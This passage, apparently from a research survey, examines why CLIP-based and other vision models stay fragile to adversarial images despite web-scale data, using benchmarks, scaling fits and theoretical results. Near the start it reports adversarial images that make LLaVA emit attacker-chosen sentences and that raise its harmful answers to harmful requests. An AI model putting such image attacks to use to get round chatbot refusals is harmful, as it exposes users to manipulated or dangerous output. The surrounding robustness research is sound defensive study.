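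CLIP was trained on about 300 times as much data as ImageNet contains, but smaller changes were enough to fool it. Its clean accuracy was also lower in this comparison, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, the measurements show no sign of robustness gains too small to raise robust accuracy above zero.

Attacks on chatbots that use CLIP's image network are just as effective. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, testing each sentence on 25 photographs. All 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255. In one example at 4/255, LLaVA responded to an altered photograph of a train by advising the user to sell their stocks. Images altered to fool OpenFlamingo also cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two chatbots have different language models and share only the image network.

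Altered images can also make a chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 such requests when the accompanying image was unaltered, 24 when the image was altered by up to 16/255, and 36 when it was altered by up to 64/255, which is easily visible.

Google's PaliGemma combines a language model with the image network of SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that a developer who wants to repair the image network may have to retrain the language model too.

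### A test that favoured CLIP

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a more favourable result for CLIP in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*. They wanted to use CLIP in place of a human to judge whether a heavily altered image still shows the same object, so it should be hard to fool. To test this, they compared it with XCiT-L12, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained adversarially. They report that CLIP was more robust to the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step gradient attack.

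The published numbers are instead the probabilities that each model assigns, over 80 steps, to one correct class and to one wrong class chosen by the attacker.

| Step | CLIP, correct class | CLIP, wrong class | XCiT-L12, correct class | XCiT-L12, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.005 | 0.744 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 0.401 | 0.136 | 0.256 | 0.312 |
| 80 | 0.181 | 0.334 | 0.134 | 0.521 |

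Under attack, XCiT-L12 predicts the wrong class by step 40, and CLIP does by step 80. Zhang and colleagues note that continuing the attack fools CLIP too.

This comparison cannot establish that CLIP is the more robust model. The figures cover only one pair of classes and do not include robust accuracy. XCiT-L12 also started with 14 times as much probability on the wrong class, so the attack had to raise it by less. The two models' probabilities are not directly comparable, because they depend on how each model scales its raw scores. The attack targeted only one wrong class, although any wrong answer counts as a failure.

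A true one-step attack would not settle how robust the model is either. It computes the gradient at the original image, then steps to the edge of the budget on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in that direction. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031 of the pixel range, the step is about 30 times as long as the change typically needed to make CLIP fail. The loss can curve considerably over that distance, so the step may end at an image the model still classifies correctly. A many-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* ran both kinds of attack at 8/255 on several versions of CLIP. The largest kept 14.6% accuracy against the one-step attack and 0% against the many-step attacks.

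Zhang and colleagues add that a company could protect CLIP by concealing its gradients. But some attacks can estimate the gradients by making small changes to an image and observing how the model's output changes. Two such attacks reduced one CLIP model's accuracy from 66.9% to about 43% in the same benchmark, while the corresponding model trained on ImageNet fell only from 84.2% to about 76%.

Their claim that CLIP resists images altered to fool other models is better supported. In the benchmark, such images had only a small effect on the same CLIP model, which still scored about 63%. But OpenAI has published CLIP's parameters, so an attacker can target it directly.

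### Words written on the picture

CLIP also has a weakness that models trained only on ImageNet largely lack. If someone writes the word "boathouse" on a photograph of a bald eagle, CLIP may label the picture a boathouse. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it requires no gradients or knowledge of the model's parameters.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* turned the idea into a test. For each image, the researchers picked a wrong class at random and printed its name at random places, eight on ImageNet photographs and four on CIFAR-10's smaller images. They report an average drop of 34.7% for CLIP and found that CLIP was much more vulnerable than models trained on ImageNet.

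CLIP's training on captions may explain this. Words that appear in a picture, such as the name on a shop front or the title on a book cover, often appear in its caption too, so a network that can read them will match pictures with captions better. Earlier research had found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Reading is of little use to a model trained on ImageNet, which has to choose among 1,000 fixed categories.

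The picture still shows an eagle, so this is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. But a pixel budget describes it poorly, because a few pixels change a lot and the rest stay the same. People can see the alteration, but it doesn't confuse them.

A shortage of ordinary data does not explain this failure well. Training on more captioned images would improve CLIP's ability to read and strengthen the association it learns between written words and captions. It would help only if enough of the images contained misleading text and had captions that did not mention it, and such images are presumably rare on the web.

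The same benchmark also includes versions of CLIP in which an algorithm searched for the best wording of the category descriptions. This usually raised accuracy on clean images by one or two points but hardly changed robustness to typographic and pixel attacks.

Attackers may also resort to text when fainter changes stop working. Wang and colleagues ran an ordinary pixel attack on a chatbot they had trained adversarially. The attack was not designed to produce writing, but in some cases the perturbation formed legible words.

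### What more ordinary data buys

Researchers can measure the value of extra data more easily on milder tests, where models do not all score zero. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on six kinds of visible alteration:

- random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern, such as circles, laid over the image
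- a second, more adjustable family of patterns made of nested polygons
- the object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity
- paintings, embroidery, sketches and other artistic versions of the object

They set no perturbation budget, because people can still recognise the objects. They also did not search for the alteration that would do most harm to a particular model, so the results describe typical damage, not the worst case. For each model they averaged the attack success rate within each kind and then across the six. The line that best fits the 36 averages is

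$$\text{attack success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}),$$

with the rate in percent. Ten times as many images go with a rate about three points lower. The line gives 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and 23% for one trained on 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase in data removes little more than a third of the failures.

Extending the line shows how slow this is. An attack success rate of 5% would require

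$$\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}) = \frac{55.53-5}{3.16} \approx 16,$$

or about $10^{16}$ images. This is roughly 450,000 times the largest training set in the comparison, and more than a million pictures for every person alive.

The estimate is very sensitive to how one fits the line. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled images and to the others. These lines reach 5% at about 600 trillion and 20 trillion images respectively, well below $10^{16}$ but still far more than any existing collection contains. At a billion images, the web-crawled line is between six and seven points higher, perhaps because web images and captions are noisier.

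A more serious difficulty is that models with more data also tend to be larger. The correlation between the two in this set of models is 0.59. When the researchers fitted both together, they obtained

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

In this fit, ten times as many images lower the rate by less than half a percentage point, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points. For a model as large as the biggest DINOv2, the formula predicts that lowering the rate to 5% would take more than $10^{41}$ images. That extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, but the fit shows that most of the apparent benefit of data in the simpler formula could come from model size.

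The joint fit may underestimate the effect of data, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, image resolution and training method, and a formula with two variables cannot separate all of these. Two CLIP models with the same architecture and the same method of collecting images allow a closer comparison. The attack success rate was 27.1% for the model trained on 400 million images and 24.3% for the one trained on 2.5 billion. That is a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the simpler formula's estimate. On the densest polygon pattern, however, the attack success rate rose from 69.0% to 72.7% with the larger dataset.

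The choice of images and the training recipe can matter more than the number of images. DINOv2's largest version had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million images. For that amount of data, the simple formula predicts about 30%, and the joint formula, which also accounts for model size, predicts about 20%. The largest SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models came close to DINOv2's rate but used about 155 times as much data. A vision transformer trained on only 14 million labelled images reached 16.8%, lower than any of four CLIP models trained on 400 million to 2.5 billion images.

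Zimmerli and colleagues credit DINOv2's lead to careful selection of its training images. But selection may also have weakened one of the four CLIP models, which was trained on two billion images filtered for quality. It handled colour changes well but did worse than the model trained on 400 million images when circles covered much of the picture. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

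People do better than the models. Six volunteers sorted pictures into ten categories, with 25 pictures at each of four strengths of the densest polygon pattern, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength. At the greatest strength, CLIP scored 69.1%, a mid-sized DINOv2 86.5% and an ordinary ResNet-50 26.2%. Six people are a small sample, but the wide gap between them and the ResNet is unlikely to be due to chance.

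The same experiment included a ResNet-50 trained for three more rounds on ImageNet, with a polygon pattern laid over half the images. It scored 87.2% at the greatest strength, slightly above DINOv2, although the pattern used in training was sparser and fainter than the one in the test. DINOv2's training set has more than a hundred times as many images as ImageNet. For this one pattern, suitably altering images in a modest dataset therefore worked as well as using a far larger dataset and a different training method. The improvement carried over to patterns with other shapes and rotations, but much less to colours that had not appeared in training.

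### Why gains on natural images do not carry over

CLIP performs best under natural distribution shift, where the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source than ImageNet's photographs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other as part of CLIP.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained as CLIP |
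|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| Artistic versions of objects | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| Everyday objects in unusual positions | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Photographs selected for difficulty | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet under a many-step attack at 8/255 | 0.1% | 0% |

CLIP is 16 points behind on ImageNet but ahead on every other natural test in the table. Its lead on the difficult photographs is somewhat inflated, because that dataset consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified.

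Researchers often express the advantage as effective robustness,

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a_{\text{ImageNet}}),$$

where $a_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new source, $a_{\text{ImageNet}}$ is accuracy on ImageNet, and β is the accuracy on the new source that other models with the same ImageNet score typically reach. A positive value means that the model loses less than expected when the source changes. All the CLIP models in the benchmark have positive values on average over the natural shifts. This does not always make them more accurate. One CLIP vision transformer did slightly worse than its ImageNet-trained counterpart on both the difficult photographs and the objects in unusual positions.

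Broader training data explain much of the advantage. ImageNet is mostly photographs, while the web also contains paintings, cartoons and embroidery, so artistic test images are much less new to CLIP than to an ImageNet model. Some of the test images may also have been in CLIP's training set. The benchmark's researchers looked for such overlap and concluded that it could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

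The results of Zimmerli and colleagues fit this account. As training data increased across their 36 models, the attack success rate fell much more steeply on artistic images than on images with noise, blur or weather effects. They suggest that large collections contain many artistic images but few images with these effects.

A worst-case perturbation is of another kind altogether. Against a linear classifier with weights $w$, as in the Gaussian dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, the attacker's small changes all push the same way and lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the changes have the same size but random directions, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. When the weights are of equal size, the ratio between the two is

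$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} = \sqrt{d},$$

which is about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Random changes would have to be hundreds of times larger to do the same harm. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image its gradient plays the role of $w$.

Xing and colleagues measured CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets. It was 61.5% without noise and 61.6% with random noise of up to 4/255, but an adversarial attack limited to 1/255 reduced it to 2.7%.

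Collecting more images exposes a model to more random variation, such as camera noise, compression and resizing by websites, and differences in lighting. It adds hardly any worst-case changes, because none of this variation is tailored to the gradient of a particular network.

DINOv2 is highly robust to visible alterations but highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When Belousov and colleagues blurred photographs, compressed them or removed their colour, its smallest version still named objects with between 94% and 95% accuracy. The cosine between the original and new output vectors was 0.88 after blurring and 0.98 after compression. The attack at 3/255, which is much harder to see than the blur, reduced the cosine to 0.2 and accuracy to zero. The largest version had the lowest attack success rate of the 36 models on visible alterations, but less than 1% of its answers on ImageNet survived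 a white-box attack.

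## Can a model trained on unlimited ordinary data still be fragile?

Proofs show that, for some kinds of data, a model trained on unlimited ordinary examples can still be fragile. If the classifier that makes the fewest errors on ordinary examples is fragile, more examples only bring the model produced by standard training closer to that classifier. In other cases, an accurate and robust network exists, but gradient training finds one that is accurate but fragile. The proofs concern artificial data and small or simplified networks, so how well they explain CLIP's fragility depends on how closely photographs resemble the artificial data.

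### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

In the Gaussian dataset of Schmidt and colleagues, the noise is equally strong in every entry, and the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy is also robust. It may not be robust when some entries are noisier than others.

Suppose each example consists of two measurements. The large one averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a variance of 1. The small one averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.01. The small measurement predicts the label better because its average is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the large measurement. But shifting it by 0.2 toward the opposite class makes its average zero in both classes, so it no longer distinguishes them.

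A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Let the budget ε limit the overall length of the attacker's change, as in Prach and Lampert's tests, not the change to each entry. The attacker can then lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which gives

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

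Here μ = (1, 0.2) contains the averages of the positive class, Σ contains the variances, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the weights that maximise each accuracy:

$$w_{\text{ordinary}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

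The ordinary optimum weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. The weights are (1, 20), so it relies mainly on the faint measurement. The average score is 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can lower the score by 0.3 × √401, or about 6, which takes the average from 5 to about −1.

The robust optimum adds τ to each variance before dividing. For a budget of 0.3, τ is about 0.30 and the weights are about (0.77, 0.65). The table also includes a classifier that uses the averages alone as weights.

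| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Averages as weights | (1, 0.2) | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| Robust optimum | (0.77, 0.65) | 87.8% | 78.0% |

The attacker's best move against the robust optimum shifts the positive class's averages from (1, 0.2) to about (0.77, 0.0065). The faint measurement then carries almost no information about the label. Dividing the shifted averages by the variances gives (0.77, 0.65), so the robust optimum is the ordinary optimum for data the attacker has already shifted.

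More ordinary data can't remove this fragility. With unlimited examples, an algorithm can determine μ and Σ exactly, and if it minimises ordinary error it will arrive at the weights (1, 20). The cruder classifier that ignores the variances is much more robust, so learning the ordinary task better can make a model more fragile.

If both variances were 1, both formulas would give weights in the direction (1, 0.2), with 84.6% clean and 76.4% robust accuracy. No classifier could improve on either figure, so training on enough ordinary data would lead to the most robust classifier. In general, the classifier with the best clean accuracy also has the best robust accuracy if the variance is the same in every direction that helps to separate the classes.

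Photographs look more like the unequal case, since Prach and Lampert found directions along which CIFAR-10 images vary very little but which still predict the label well. But photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions, so the formulas cannot predict how much robustness standard training loses on them.

Kumano proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that learns in context. Its prompt contains labelled examples of a task, called demonstrations, and it predicts the label of a new input without changing its parameters. All tasks share the same averages and variances, but each rotates the axes at random. The model therefore cannot memorise which direction is faint and must infer it from the demonstrations. The attacker alters only the new input.

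After adversarial training on $T$ tasks with $N$ demonstrations each, a sufficiently deep model's robust error is within order $1/\sqrt{T}+1/N$ of the lowest possible. After standard training, a constant gap remains even with infinite $T$ and $N$, unless the relevant variances are equal. The theorem does not give the size of this gap, which can be small when the variances are similar.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, Kumano trained ten-layer models on 40,000 tasks with 100,000 demonstrations each. The adversarially trained model essentially reached the lowest possible robust error, while the standard model's error stayed far above it.

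The pattern was similar for six-layer transformers distinguishing two classes of photographs they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, standard training gave 78.0% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 74.6% and 62.4%. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

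In this model, robust prediction also needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ demonstrations to come as close to its optimum as ordinary prediction comes to its own with one. The lower-bound claim and the adversarial-data claim therefore hold here, but the ordinary-data claim fails. Kumano cautions that nobody yet knows how useful adversarial pretraining would be at the scale of today's largest models.

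### What robustness costs in accuracy

The robust optimum in the two-measurement example loses 11 points of clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data, every classifier faces such a trade-off. Each example in the paper's dataset has one reliable entry, which equals the label with probability $p$, and $d$ faint entries, each with mean η times the label and variance 1.

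With $p$ = 0.95, $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single faint entry predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each entry by 0.06 can shift the mean of every faint entry from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is far too small to reverse the reliable entry, which is always +1 or −1.

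Tsipras and colleagues show that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the attacker's budget is at least 2η. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%.

The attacker can make a positive example look exactly like a negative one whose reliable entry is wrong. Such negative examples occur naturally, in 5% of cases. A classifier with very high clean accuracy has to label nearly all of these negative examples correctly, so it also labels the attacked positive examples negative. This argument holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on.

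Tsipras and colleagues also analyse a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, trained with complete knowledge of this distribution. For suitable values of $p$ and η, minimising its ordinary loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of $p$ with or without an attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples, because once the faint entries have crossed zero, the other label may be the more probable one given the measurements. The same objection applies to the two-measurement example. The ordinary optimum always chooses the more probable label, so an attack succeeds only by producing measurements more typical of the other class.

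The paper acknowledges that this depends on how one defines an adversarial example. The objection is weaker for photographs because people still see the same object in the altered picture, and their judgement determines the correct answer even if faint pixel patterns now indicate another class.

Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial training would still reduce accuracy on real images if there were more training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, particularly on handwritten digits, but reduced it on larger training sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) reports that the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, and suggests that the gap could vanish with infinite data. It points out that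 people classify both altered and unaltered images well, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist.

That argument is persuasive for everyday photographs, although CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are limited evidence about infinite data. But even if a robust classifier could be just as accurate as a fragile one, standard training might not favor it, as in Prach and Lampert's artificial dataset.

### When training picks the fragile network

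*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) lists several reasons why known algorithms might fail to produce robust classifiers. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, or the data may be sufficient but the computation infeasible. The paper argues against the second explanation by proving that, under a standard assumption about the distribution, relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists.

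Gradient training may fail to find a robust network even when one is easy to construct. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form $k$ clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The clusters might stand for breeds of dog and cat, with "dog" and "cat" as the labels. Each cluster centre has length $\sqrt d$, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another, so the clusters lie far apart.

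The networks have two layers of ReLU units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and outputs zero if the result is negative. The second layer adds up the units' outputs with positive or negative weights.

Frei and colleagues construct a robust network by hand, with one unit for each cluster. A constant of −2 keeps each unit inactive except near its own cluster. Around any typical input only one unit is active, so small changes in the directions of the other clusters have no effect. An attacker must move the input by more than $\sqrt d/8$ to change the answer.

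Gradient training finds a different network. Earlier work had shown that once such a network fits its training data well enough, continued training drives the parameters θ towards a solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i,$$

or at least towards a point that meets the usual first-order conditions for a solution. Training thus favours small parameters that still give every example a clear score. A preference of this kind, which comes from the training method and appears nowhere in the loss, is called an implicit bias.

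A network with small parameters can still be fragile. Suppose 50 clusters are positive and their centres are exactly at right angles to each other. A network could use 50 units, each pointing at one centre, or a single unit pointing at their average. Ignoring constants, the single unit reaches the same scores with about a seventh ($1/\sqrt{50}$) of the summed squared parameters. But it responds to all 50 directions at once, so an attacker can move the input slightly along each of them and the effects add up.

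Frei and colleagues prove that every network meeting these conditions has this weakness, however many units it contains. If each label has a fixed share of the $k$ clusters, an attacker can change the answer on almost all new inputs by moving them a distance of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. As the number of clusters grows, this distance falls far below the robust network's $\sqrt d/8$. The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on almost every input and on every network that training could reach.

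The number of training examples $n$ does not appear in $\sqrt{d/k}$. The theorem requires at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, and sets an upper limit that grows faster than any power of $d$. For 100 clusters and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, the formulas give a range from about 14,000 to about 90 trillion examples, at 99% confidence. The network classifies new inputs correctly throughout this range, but adding examples does not remove its vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

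The upper limit is there because, with exponentially many examples, some would land close to the centre of a cluster with the opposite label, and networks that fit such examples are much harder to analyse mathematically. It does not mean that the network becomes robust at that point.

The ordinary examples contain the information a robust classifier needs. When the clusters are narrow, an attacker must move an input a distance of order $\sqrt d$ to fool a nearest-neighbour rule that uses the same unperturbed examples. The fragility in this setting therefore comes from how the network learns.

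*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves an earlier theorem about networks trained on $m$ nearly orthogonal examples in $d$ dimensions. A single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the network's answer on all of them. This size shrinks as $m$ grows, so within the theorem's range more examples make the network more fragile. The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples and generally requires $m$ to be smaller than $d$. In experiments with much larger datasets, the same kind of perturbation still changed almost all the answers, and wider networks did not require a larger perturbation.

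*Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that "feature averaging", the tendency to merge separate patterns, is a key cause of fragility in deep networks. The theorems of Frei et al. and Vardi et al. apply only to two-layer networks trained until they fit every example. Web-scale models are much deeper, and training for many of them ends long before that point.

The result also depends on the type of unit. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU output of a unit with weights $w$ by

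$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p$ = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. A larger $p$ multiplies the response to an input of length 1 by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the weights. If a class has 50 clusters and $p$ is 3, a unit that points at the class average responds to each cluster centre only 1/50 as strongly as a ReLU unit would. A unit that points at one centre still responds to that centre as strongly as a ReLU unit would, so using a separate unit for each cluster becomes the better choice.

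Min and Vidal scale the cluster centres to length 1, which puts them √2 apart. With k clusters, the network that averages its clusters begins to fail when perturbations reach a length of about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. The network with separate units withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres.

Min and Vidal prove these figures for networks they construct by hand. Their claim that gradient training finds those networks is partly a conjecture, which their experiments support. On real datasets, shallow networks with the new units were also much more robust than ReLU networks, without adversarial training. Changing the architecture can therefore provide some of the robustness that more ordinary data does not, although they tested this only on shallow networks.

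### When the network is too small

Standard training might also fail because the network has too few parameters to fit its data smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. When this constant is small, a small change to the input can change the output only slightly.

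Their theorem concerns a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples of dimension $d$. The labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the network's average squared error on the training examples is below $\sigma^2$ by an amount $a$, then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

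About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ training examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. At a fixed network size, more data makes a smooth fit harder, since a hundredfold increase in $n$ raises the minimum Lipschitz constant tenfold.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most inputs. If the labels are random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ of them with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the labels unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the square root in the law.

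Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires one to ten million parameters. For a version of ImageNet with 14 million images, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates, which depend on guesses about the images' effective dimension and the noise in the labels, "highly speculative".

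The same guess of about 2,000 effective dimensions would give 800 billion parameters for CLIP's 400 million images, far more than any CLIP model has. But it is doubtful that the law applies to models trained on web-scale data, because it covers only networks that fit their training labels more closely than noise would let them predict new ones, which requires memorising some of the noise. A language model trained on most of its text about once has little opportunity to memorise noise, since the text is new when the model predicts it.

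Bubeck and Sellke note that one could avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. CLIP is less clearly exempt because it was trained on the same images repeatedly, but how far it memorised particular captions is uncertain.

The bound is also weaker without isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) allow any distribution over a bounded space and obtain a bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, which places no real constraint on a network with at least as many parameters as training examples. They also prove a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for networks of any size. For 400 million examples and the 28 effective dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimated for CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 2.

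Fitting training examples smoothly is also different from classifying new examples correctly under attack, and Bubeck and Sellke left the link between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) establishes part of that link. It shows that if the attacker's budget is small enough, a smooth function that fits its training examples below the noise level must have a larger worst-case loss on new data than on those examples. In the paper's main analysis, the minimum Lipschitz constant is still of order $n^{1/d}$.

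Even where the law applies, a large network is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. In the setting Frei and colleagues analyzed, they proved that gradient training produces fragile networks at any width. Pulfer and colleagues found similar evidence in their tests of DINOv2, where the largest model was hardly more robust than the smallest.

### When features share neurons

Another explanation based on limited capacity is superposition, the overlap of features inside a network. Interpretability researchers think that networks represent many features, such as "fur" or "written in French", as directions in the space of their neurons' activity. With 500 neurons, only 500 directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap.

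If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with directions of length 1, the network reads the strength of feature $j$ as

$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Features that overlap with a target feature interfere with the model's reading of it. This interference is usually small because an ordinary input contains only a few features, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change the strength of every feature by 0.05. The interference then adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading, ten times as much as changing the target feature itself by 0.05.

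Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since rare features can share neurons with little loss of accuracy. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features shared neurons in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the fragile networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

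The evidence from real networks covers only how training for robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a small image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different limits on the size of adversarial perturbations. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. An attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

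Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether robustness would change too. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore many faint patterns. The network would then have fewer features to represent, so the autoencoder would do better even if interference was not the main cause of the fragility.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an artificial task. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded and closely matched the perturbations the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between classes.

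Stevinson and colleagues then trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. In a transformer without the narrow layer it was 0.14, but it rose to 0.79 when strong regularisation pushed the network to use fewer dimensions. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore seems to explain little about attacks on networks that have enough dimensions for their classes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

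Neither paper measures how superposition changes as a training set grows. A larger and more varied training set presumably contains more features worth representing, so at a fixed network size it could increase interference and make a model more fragile. CLIP is more fragile than a similar transformer trained on ImageNet, which would fit this prediction, but CLIP's lower clean accuracy may be a simpler explanation.

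## What changes when the web-scale data are attacked during training?

After standard training, CLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 is 0%. Briefly continuing the training on attacked images raises it to about 35% or 43%, depending on the method, and a similar model trained on attacked images from the start reached 60.0%. Most of this rise must come from training on attacked images, because no change in data or model size alone has had a comparable effect. It is less clear why the model trained this way from the start does so much better than the others.

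### A short round of attacks on a finished model

Xing and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. Standard fine-tuning on TinyImageNet barely improved CLIP's robustness. When they attacked the images during fine-tuning, robust accuracy on that dataset reached 48.0%, compared with 1.1% without the attacks in the same test, and clean accuracy was about six points lower. Both versions started from the same model and used the same images, so a shortage of images cannot explain the difference in robustness.

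The adversarial method in that comparison was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. TeCoA uses CLIP as a classifier, with one sentence $t_k$ for each class in the training set. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \; -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}.$$

The attacker looks for the altered image $z$ that matches the correct sentence least, and training then adjusts the image network φ to restore the match. The text network ψ does not change.

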